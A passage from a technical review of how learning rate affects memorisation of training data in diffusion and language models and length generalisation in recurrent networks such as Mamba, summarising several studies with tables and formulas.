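With groups of three pixels and 4,096 training images, a diffusion model learned the rule after about 10,000 steps. Copying began after about 460,000 steps, according to a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their runs. Each extra pixel per group multiplied the time needed to learn the rule by about ten but hardly changed the time before copying began, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images. With groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images began copying before they could learn the rule, while models with larger training sets had enough time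 to learn it first.

The team also trained GPT-style models, which generate an image one pixel at a time, as a language model generates text. These models began copying 4,096 images after only about 6,700 steps, according to the corresponding formula. The researchers suggest that diffusion models take longer to begin copying because the noise added at each step acts as data augmentation.

They then varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.003, with groups of six pixels and 4,096 images. Both kinds of model learned the rule and began copying earliest at 0.0001. At 0.001 and above, neither kind learned the rule and copying mostly disappeared, so the highest rates prevented memorisation only by preventing useful learning. The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about how well the diffusion model learned the rule at 0.00001 and 0.0003, so its exact performance at those rates is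 unclear. Results in this setting also vary by chance. In one of three diffusion runs at the usual rate, the model never learned the rule.

In the GPT-style models, weight decay separated learning the rule from copying better than the learning rate did. A weight decay of 0.3 gave the longest interval between the two. In the diffusion models, moderate weight decay had little effect on when either happened.

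Another result limits how far Wu and colleagues' theorem can explain copying. When a diffusion model began to copy, its loss was lower on training images than on new valid images only at noise levels between about 0.2 and 2. Their proof requires gaps at least eight times the noise level, and the nearest valid images are usually about 2.8 apart. Even if the proof extended beyond one-dimensional data, it would therefore usually apply only at noise levels up to about 0.35, which excludes most of that range.

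### Which training images a diffusion model memorises

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether diffusion models memorise typical or unusual examples first. Neither varied the learning rate, but their results affect how to interpret a drop in copying.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that these models memorise typical examples first. They trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules are much more common than others. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. Strings built from common parts appeared earlier, although no string occurred twice in the training set.

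The same happened with 10,000 photographs from CelebA, where the researchers used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each face was. In both experiments, the models also overused common features before they began to make complete copies, a phase that counting only complete copies would miss.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, found that models can retain very unusual images even when the training data contains only a single copy. Their test runs an image through the model many times at a fixed noise level, using each output as the next input. If the result stays close to the original, the model has retained the image at that noise level. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which the model retains the image.

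In a simplified case with one isolated example and one neighbour at a distance $d$, the critical scale is approximately

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

when the example's share of the training set, $\theta$, is small. For one copy among 10,000 images, this is $0.23d$, and for eight copies it is $0.26d$. Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, so an image's isolation matters far more than a few extra copies.

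To test this, López Amado and colleagues trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus a different set of extra images for each model. Each extra image appeared 1 to 32 times in the training set. The extra images ranged from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs to coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest of the training set. They generated 100,000 images from each model. The models reproduced extra images of every type only when the training set contained at least about eight copies of the original.

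The critical scale could detect the coloured digits after one copy, but ordinary photographs only after eight. Among added images that the models never generated, it flagged 88.2% of the coloured digits and 25.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of images the model hadn't trained on.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns what a model generates and the other concerns what it stores. A model can store an isolated image but almost never generate it, because few paths from random noise lead to it, while typical images are easier to reach. A learning rate that makes the model generate fewer copies of its training images may therefore leave the most unusual ones stored in its weights, and these matter most for the claim about rare examples.

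### An early result on language models

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how many times a language model must see its training text to memorise it. They counted a token as memorised if the model gave it the highest probability of any token at that point in the text. They trained on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles.

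As the learning rate rose, the number of passes needed to reach 90% first fell and then rose again, so whether a larger rate speeds up or slows down memorisation depends on which rates are compared. Larger models needed fewer passes at any given rate and were generally less sensitive to the rate. The measure also counts tokens that a model could predict from grammar or general knowledge, but a model could hardly reach 90% on those alone. The result is several years old, and the shape of the curve matters more than the numbers.

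### Private details in fine-tuning data

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia language models, most with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, on three kinds of record:

- Student essays contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The curators had replaced the real ones with realistic substitutes.
- Each clinical case had a made-up patient number. The models learned to give the diagnosis from the case description, and the memorisation test supplied only the patient number.
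- Artificial job applications contained contact details for the models to extract. The memorisation test supplied only the applicant's name and application number.

The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and each run stopped at its lowest validation loss. To score memorisation, the researchers compared details from the training records with details from records not used in training. They rescaled the result so that 0 means the measure separates the two groups no better than chance and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A value of 0.5 means a detail from the training records scores higher than one from the other records 75% of the time.

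Memorisation rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs, each using a different combination of data, model size and training-set size. The table gives approximate averages at the lowest and highest learning rates.

| Measure | Student essays | Clinical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the detail | near 0 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| TRA | 0.45 → 0.6 | about 0.65 throughout |

TRA changed much less because it compares two models trained at the same rate. A larger rate makes a model more confident about everything it trained on, and the comparison removes the confidence that both models share. By TRA, the measure closest to Feldman's memorisation score, the learning rate had a modest effect on the essays and almost none on the clinical cases.

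Longer training doesn't explain why memorisation increased with the learning rate. On the essays, the smallest Pythia model trained for nine or ten epochs at the lowest rate and three to five at higher rates, yet it memorised least at the lowest rate. The researchers also compared runs at equal training loss. On 200 clinical cases, once every run had fitted the training data, the probability measure was still 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the largest rate than at the smallest. The gap in TRA was about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and about 0.05 for the smallest model.

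Another experiment mixed 20 clinical cases into a training set of 2,000 job applications. After 24 epochs, an ordinary run gave the 20 diagnoses 4,417 times as much probability as its reference model did. A run with a lower learning rate was still near a ratio of 1, which is chance level, after 129 epochs. These results come from one random seed and a different measure, so they aren't comparable with the table. The large contrast disappeared in bigger models, which learned the main task within one or two epochs.

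Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a large step stores more of an example before updates from other examples can erase it. To explore this, they trained on one clinical case at a time instead of averaging over 16. A single pass then produced as much memorisation as 70 epochs of ordinary training at the same rate. On the essays, where only a few tokens in each long document are private, the single pass produced less memorisation than ordinary training. They say they can't explain why small rates lead to less memorisation for the same performance.

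They advise using the smallest rate that reaches the required performance. In these experiments, larger rates didn't generalise better either. The loss on new records rose slightly as the rate increased to 0.0002, and much more at 0.0005. The advice might not hold where a larger rate makes the model better at its task.

A lower rate slows the learning of every token, private or not. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore propose a more selective method, which penalises any token to which the model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. In a set of 2,000 job applications, 20 of which contained a random number to memorise, the penalty brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model and barely raised the loss on new data.

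### Learning rate decay and rare facts

Storing a private phone number hardly ever helps a model predict new text, but storing a rare fact may, as in Feldman's long-tail theory. Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, and it would be useful to know whether this helps a model learn rare facts.

Frequency has a strong effect on recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that at six checkpoints during training, the language model OLMo was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in its training text. It learned many frequent facts early.

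*LMEnt* (2025) tracked how models learned facts while the learning rate fell smoothly after a short warm-up. Models gained the most facts in the last interval of training, when the rate was lowest, although the overall pattern didn't follow the schedule. The paper also reports an 8% gain on facts with 1 to 10 mentions and a 5.2% loss on those with more than 1,000. These results are consistent with the idea that annealing helps networks learn rare patterns, as in You and colleagues' experiment with coloured patterns. But by late in training the models had also trained on more text, and a single schedule can't separate the effect of that from the effect of a low rate.

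Noise in the updates may matter as well. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) studied pretraining with four-bit numbers, which save memory and computation but add rounding errors. The resulting noise slowed the learning of facts, especially rarer ones. The slowdown was a factor of 1.22 when the learning rate began to fall and 1.23 when it reached zero, so lowering the rate didn't reduce it. Raising the rate didn't help either, because a larger rate amplifies the noise as much as the useful part of each update. A rare fact therefore remains just as hard to learn from a few noisy updates.

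Rarer facts were also less well learned at every stage, so we can't tell from the experiment whether rarity itself makes a fact sensitive to noise. Rounding errors also differ from mini-batch noise. Still, the result suggests one way that noisy training could suppress rare information, both useful and useless.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The studies of learning rate held different things equal when they compared rates.

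| Study | Basis of comparison | What counts as memorisation | Effect of a larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | equal rate × epochs | generated points close to training points | less memorisation |
| Wang and colleagues | equal number of steps | exact copies of training images | earlier up to 0.0001, then later or never |
| Tirumala and colleagues | passes needed to reach 90% | correct next tokens in training text | faster, then slower |
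| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | lowest validation loss or equal training loss | training details distinguishable from unseen ones | more by most measures |

The number of passes over the data may explain some of the diffusion result, because the model trained at the low learning rate saw each training point 40 times as often. It can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the lowest rate sometimes had the most passes and still produced the least memorisation.

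The stopping rule matters because the learning rate affects both how fast a network stores an example and whether it can settle on a solution that stores it. Comparing models at their lowest validation loss mostly measures speed, so it favours small rates. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers only where training can settle. But early stopping is only part of the explanation, because the clinical-case models still differed after they had fitted their training data.

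Validation loss is also a poor guide to the memorisation of rare records. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 applications with random numbers, validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When they mixed 20 such applications into a set of 2,000, the ordinary applications kept lowering validation loss for about ten epochs, and the model saw the 20 random numbers again in each epoch.

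Pretrained weights could also favour small rates, as they may have done in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. A pretrained model has already learned most of what the records have in common, such as grammar and the usual form of an address. Much of what a small rate keeps it from learning is therefore specific to each record. A network with random starting weights has to learn the common patterns as well, and a larger rate may help it do so before it memorises individual examples. The fine-tuning experiments all began with pretrained models, so they don't test this explanation.

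The results may differ because the experiments ran at different distances from the stability limit. Well below the limit, a larger step stores an example faster. Near it, the network may be unable to keep the sharp bends that storage requires. Memorisation would then rise with the learning rate and later fall, which agrees with the curves from Tirumala and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. A rate of 2 in a small diffusion model isn't comparable to 0.0005 in a language model, so the rates alone don't show where each experiment lies on such a curve. Measuring sharpness and memorisation in the same model, from very small rates up to unstable ones, would test this explanation.

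The data also differ in whether a network can learn a rule instead of memorising, which the learning rate can't change. In Barsbey and colleagues' sweeps, a network could classify the exceptions by learning the core feature, but nothing in an essay predicts a student's phone number. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied this by replacing the private detail with a number that the model could calculate from the rest of the application. With a simple rule, the model learned to calculate the number and had memorised almost nothing by the time validation loss was lowest. With four harder rules, it never learned the calculation and memorised more of the numbers.

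## Recurrent networks on long sequences: a case where large learning rates generalise worse

In the earlier cases, the learning rate changed how much a network relied on spurious features or stored individual examples. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) studies a network with no spurious features to use and no room to store examples. Many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on sequences longer than those in training. Small learning rates led to settings that worked on long sequences, but large ones did not.

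Length generalisation is the ability to handle sequences longer than those seen in training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) give a strict definition for language models. They find the position within the training length where the model predicts best, and require its predictions to be at least as good at every later position, including those beyond the training length.

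### How a linear recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. In Kamber and Parhi's network, each step updates the hidden state $h$ with the new input $y_k$ and then predicts the next input:

$$h_{k+1} = W_1 h_k + W_2\, y_k, \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{k+1} = W_3 h_{k+1}.$$

The network is linear, so its prediction is a weighted sum of all past inputs:

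$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = M_0\, y_k + M_1\, y_{k-1} + \dots + M_k\, y_0, \qquad M_i = W_3 W_1^i W_2 .$$

The Markov parameter $M_i$ determines how much an input affects the output $i$ steps later. The training loss on sequences of $T$ inputs depends only on $M_0$ to $M_{T-1}$, but every prediction on a longer sequence also depends on later parameters.

Suppose there are two inputs per training sequence, and the lowest loss requires $M_0 = 0.6$ and $M_1 = 0.3$. Take a hidden state of three numbers. The first stores the latest input and the second stores the input before it. The third is $\lambda$ times its own previous value, plus the latest input. The network predicts

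$$\hat{y} = -0.4\,h^{(1)} + (0.3 - \lambda)\,h^{(2)} + h^{(3)} .$$

The table shows the predictions of two such networks after an input of 1 followed by zeros.

| Prediction number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.0005 |
| Network with $\lambda = 2$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2,048 |

The two networks' first two predictions are identical for any inputs, so no amount of training data of that length can distinguish them. From the third prediction on, the input's effect gradually fades in one network and doubles at every step in the other.

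### The spectral radius

Each step multiplies the hidden state by the recurrent matrix $W_1$. The matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions by fixed factors, called its eigenvalues. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and $\lambda$, so the spectral radius is $|\lambda|$, which is 0.5 in one network and 2 in the other.

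An eigenvalue doesn't affect predictions if inputs can't reach its direction or if the output doesn't depend on that direction. For example, the third number could double at every step without changing any prediction if its output weight were zero. Kamber and Parhi therefore count only eigenvalues that inputs can excite and that affect the output. From here on, "spectral radius" means the largest magnitude among those eigenvalues.

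A spectral radius slightly above 1 is hard to notice in training because, at 1.01, the effect of an input grows by only 4% over four steps. Over 1,000 steps, it grows about 21,000-fold. At 0.99, it shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth over 1,000 steps. With a radius below 1, the prediction error eventually levels off, although it can remain above the lowest achievable error.

### Training below and at the edge of stability

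Kamber and Parhi generated noisy sequences from a system with four hidden quantities. The network receives two mixtures of these quantities. They trained networks with 128 numbers in the hidden state on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 inputs and tested them on sequences of 10,000. As a reference for the test error, they used the Kalman predictor, a standard formula from control engineering that is the best possible predictor for such a system.

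The experiments used full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate. Training started from the same weights for every learning rate and continued until the loss was within about 0.0000001 of its minimum. The noise makes exact prediction impossible, so a perfect fit here means the lowest possible training loss.

This setup rules out memorisation as an explanation. The network has 16,896 weights, but its predictions on the four-input training sequences depend on them only through four Markov parameters, which contain 16 numbers. The 16,384 training sequences determine all 16, so every network that fits them perfectly makes the same predictions up to the training length.

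At learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed below the edge of stability, and the networks' errors on long sequences were close to the Kalman predictor's. At larger rates, training reached the edge, and beyond the training length every network's error either levelled off above the Kalman predictor's or grew without limit.

Among the runs at the edge whose error grew without limit, the error grew faster at larger learning rates. The spectral radius also rose with the learning rate across the runs at the edge, for training lengths of both 4 and 8. These runs ended in relatively flat minima, so they are a counterexample to the idea that flatter minima always generalise better.

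The comparison between learning rates is unusually well controlled, because the data, starting weights and final training loss are the same. But the results come from one artificial system, and because every run starts from the same weights, the experiment can't show how much the outcome depends on them.

### What is proved about sharpness and the spectral radius

Kamber and Parhi prove that a recurrent network can fit the training data perfectly with any positive spectral radius, as long as its hidden state is large enough to hold a whole training sequence. Fitting the training data therefore puts no upper limit on how fast errors can grow.

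They also derive an exact formula for the sharpness of any perfect fit. For sequences with one number per step, it is

$$\text{sharpness} = 2\,\sigma_{\max}^2\big(\hat{\Sigma}^{1/2} K\big).$$

$K$ contains the derivatives of the Markov parameters $M_0$ to $M_{T-1}$ with respect to the network's weights, and $\hat{\Sigma}$ describes the size and correlation of the training inputs. The function $\sigma_{\max}$ gives the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A fit is sharp if a small change in the weights can greatly change the predictions within the training length.

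Under this formula, a large spectral radius doesn't by itself make a fit flat. In the three-number example, if the inputs have a variance of 1 and correlations that make 0.6 and 0.3 the best values, the sharpness is about 10 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 34 for $\lambda = 2$. A cap on sharpness would therefore rule out the growing network first. As in ReLU networks, rescaling the weights can also make a fit arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction, whatever the sequence length.

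Kamber and Parhi's hypothesis therefore concerns only the flattest perfect fit at each spectral radius. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sharpness of this fit never rises as the spectral radius increases, and falls at some point. If so, a large learning rate would exclude fits with a small spectral radius, because even the flattest of them would be too sharp for stable training. This would match the experiments, but it wouldn't explain which of the remaining fits training reaches, or why the excluded range extends far enough to make errors grow.

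An earlier theorem suggests that the starting weights matter too. In *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022) studied a linear recurrent network that should respond only to the latest input. If the hidden state has at least as many dimensions as the training sequences have inputs, some networks that fit the training data perfectly fail on longer sequences. One such network passes each input around a ring of cells until it returns to the output and is counted a second time.

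Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids all such fits if the weights start out symmetric, with $W_1 = W_1^\top$ and $W_3 = W_2^\top$. Every step preserves this symmetry, and in a symmetric perfect fit, old inputs don't affect the output at any sequence length. This holds for any learning rate at which training converges to a perfect fit, so large rates don't always harm length generalisation in linear recurrent networks. Kamber and Parhi's network started from random weights without this symmetry, and its task required memory.

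Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also trained networks from ordinary random weights on sequences of five inputs. The networks still worked on sequences of 15, as did two nonlinear recurrent designs. The researchers used the Adam optimiser at its common learning rate of 0.001, so the experiments don't show what a larger rate would have done.

### The opposite result in transformers

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues reported that larger learning rates helped. They fine-tuned LaMDA models, which are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on two tasks. One, called parity, was to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The other was to work out the final value of a variable in a short program.

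| | Kamber and Parhi | Anil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | linear recurrent network with 16,896 weights | pretrained transformers, mostly with 244 million to 64 billion parameters |
| Task | predict the next noisy measurement | parity; final value of a variable |
| Training length | 4, 8 or 16 inputs | up to about 20 bits; 3 to 8 program steps |
| Test length | 10,000 inputs | up to 40 bits; up to 19 program steps |
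| Optimiser | full-batch gradient descent | AdaFactor, which adapts its step sizes |
| Learning rates | 0.016 and 0.017 below the edge, larger rates at it | 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002 for parity; 0.000033, 0.00033 and 0.0033 for programs |
| Effect of a larger rate on long sequences | worse | better |

The evidence from transformers is less direct. Anil and colleagues mention the benefit to explain why they chose the largest learning rate that trained stably. They point to parity networks that had almost the same loss at the training lengths but very different accuracy on longer strings. These networks differed in batch size as well as learning rate.

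A good learning rate didn't solve the problem either. In another version of the parity task, every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained 10 to 20 ones. The network was perfect within that range but no better than guessing outside it, and larger models and more data didn't help.

The learning rates can't be compared numerically, because the optimisers differ and Anil and colleagues didn't measure sharpness. The failures also have different causes. Anil and colleagues suggest that their transformers counted the 1s and learned an answer for each count, instead of updating the parity after each bit. This shortcut resembles a spurious feature because it works only for counts seen in training. Larger learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features in the image experiments and might have weakened this shortcut too, but nobody tested that. Kamber and Parhi's data contain no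 such shortcut. Transformers also don't apply a fixed recurrent matrix once per input, so they have no direct counterpart to the spectral radius.

Newer work on transformers doesn't support a simple rule. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model for reasoning over long texts at four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0003. The second lowest, 0.0001, gave the best results for both training methods. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes length generalisation as often quite sensitive to the learning rate and the starting weights.

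### What carries over to Mamba

Kamber and Parhi were motivated by the failure of Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, on long texts. They took published Mamba models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on sequences of 131,072. The predictions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 got worse beyond the training length at every model size, in some cases drastically. For Mamba-3, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only 8–12% higher late in the sequence than near the end of the training length, and this difference may be noise. Kamber and Parhi didn't vary the learning rate in these tests, so the results confirm that the problem exists but can't show that the learning rate causes it.

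Mamba can't fail in quite the same way as the linear network because its design keeps every eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix between 0 and 1, as Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mamba Modulation*. The effect of an old input on the hidden state therefore can't grow exponentially, but the state can still grow as inputs accumulate. With an eigenvalue of 0.9999 and a constant input of 1, it reaches about 1,850 after 2,048 steps and continues towards 10,000. In a Mamba-2 model, the largest state size they measured on one set of texts rose from 175 at 2,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000, then stayed above 1,100.

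A large hidden state isn't necessarily harmful. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a model that worked well on long texts had larger states at almost every position than one that didn't. They propose that recurrent models fail when long texts produce hidden states unlike those that occurred in training. They continued training with the initial hidden state set to the final state from a different text. After about 500 extra steps, roughly 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000.

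Kamber and Parhi object that the training length can't be the whole explanation, because their networks all trained on the same short sequences and only some failed. The two accounts are compatible, because short training sequences leave several fits equally good and the learning rate can influence which one training reaches. Starting a training sequence from another sequence's final state leaves fewer equally good fits. In the three-number example, the network with $\lambda = 2$ could then start with a large third number left over from the previous sequence, and its errors would appear in the training loss.

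The little evidence on learning rates in Mamba itself doesn't clearly favour smaller ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a small Mamba-2 model with the learning rate rising from a low value to its peak over either the first 10% or the first 25% of training. Length generalisation was worse with the longer warm-up, even though the model spent more time at lower rates.

Kamber and Parhi also chose a hidden state large enough to hold the whole training sequence, which means that many different solutions fit the training data perfectly. A language model trained on thousands of tokens may have to discard information, which would leave fewer such solutions. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found that state size had no observable effect on length generalisation in its task, while training length had a strong effect.

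Recurrent models can also do well on a task much like Kamber and Parhi's. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trained a Mamba-style recurrent model and a transformer on sequences of length 30 from 10,000 random linear systems. Up to length 50, the recurrent model's error stayed fairly stable while the transformer's rose. A direct test of Kamber and Parhi's claim would be to train identical Mamba models to the same loss at several learning rates, then compare them on long texts.
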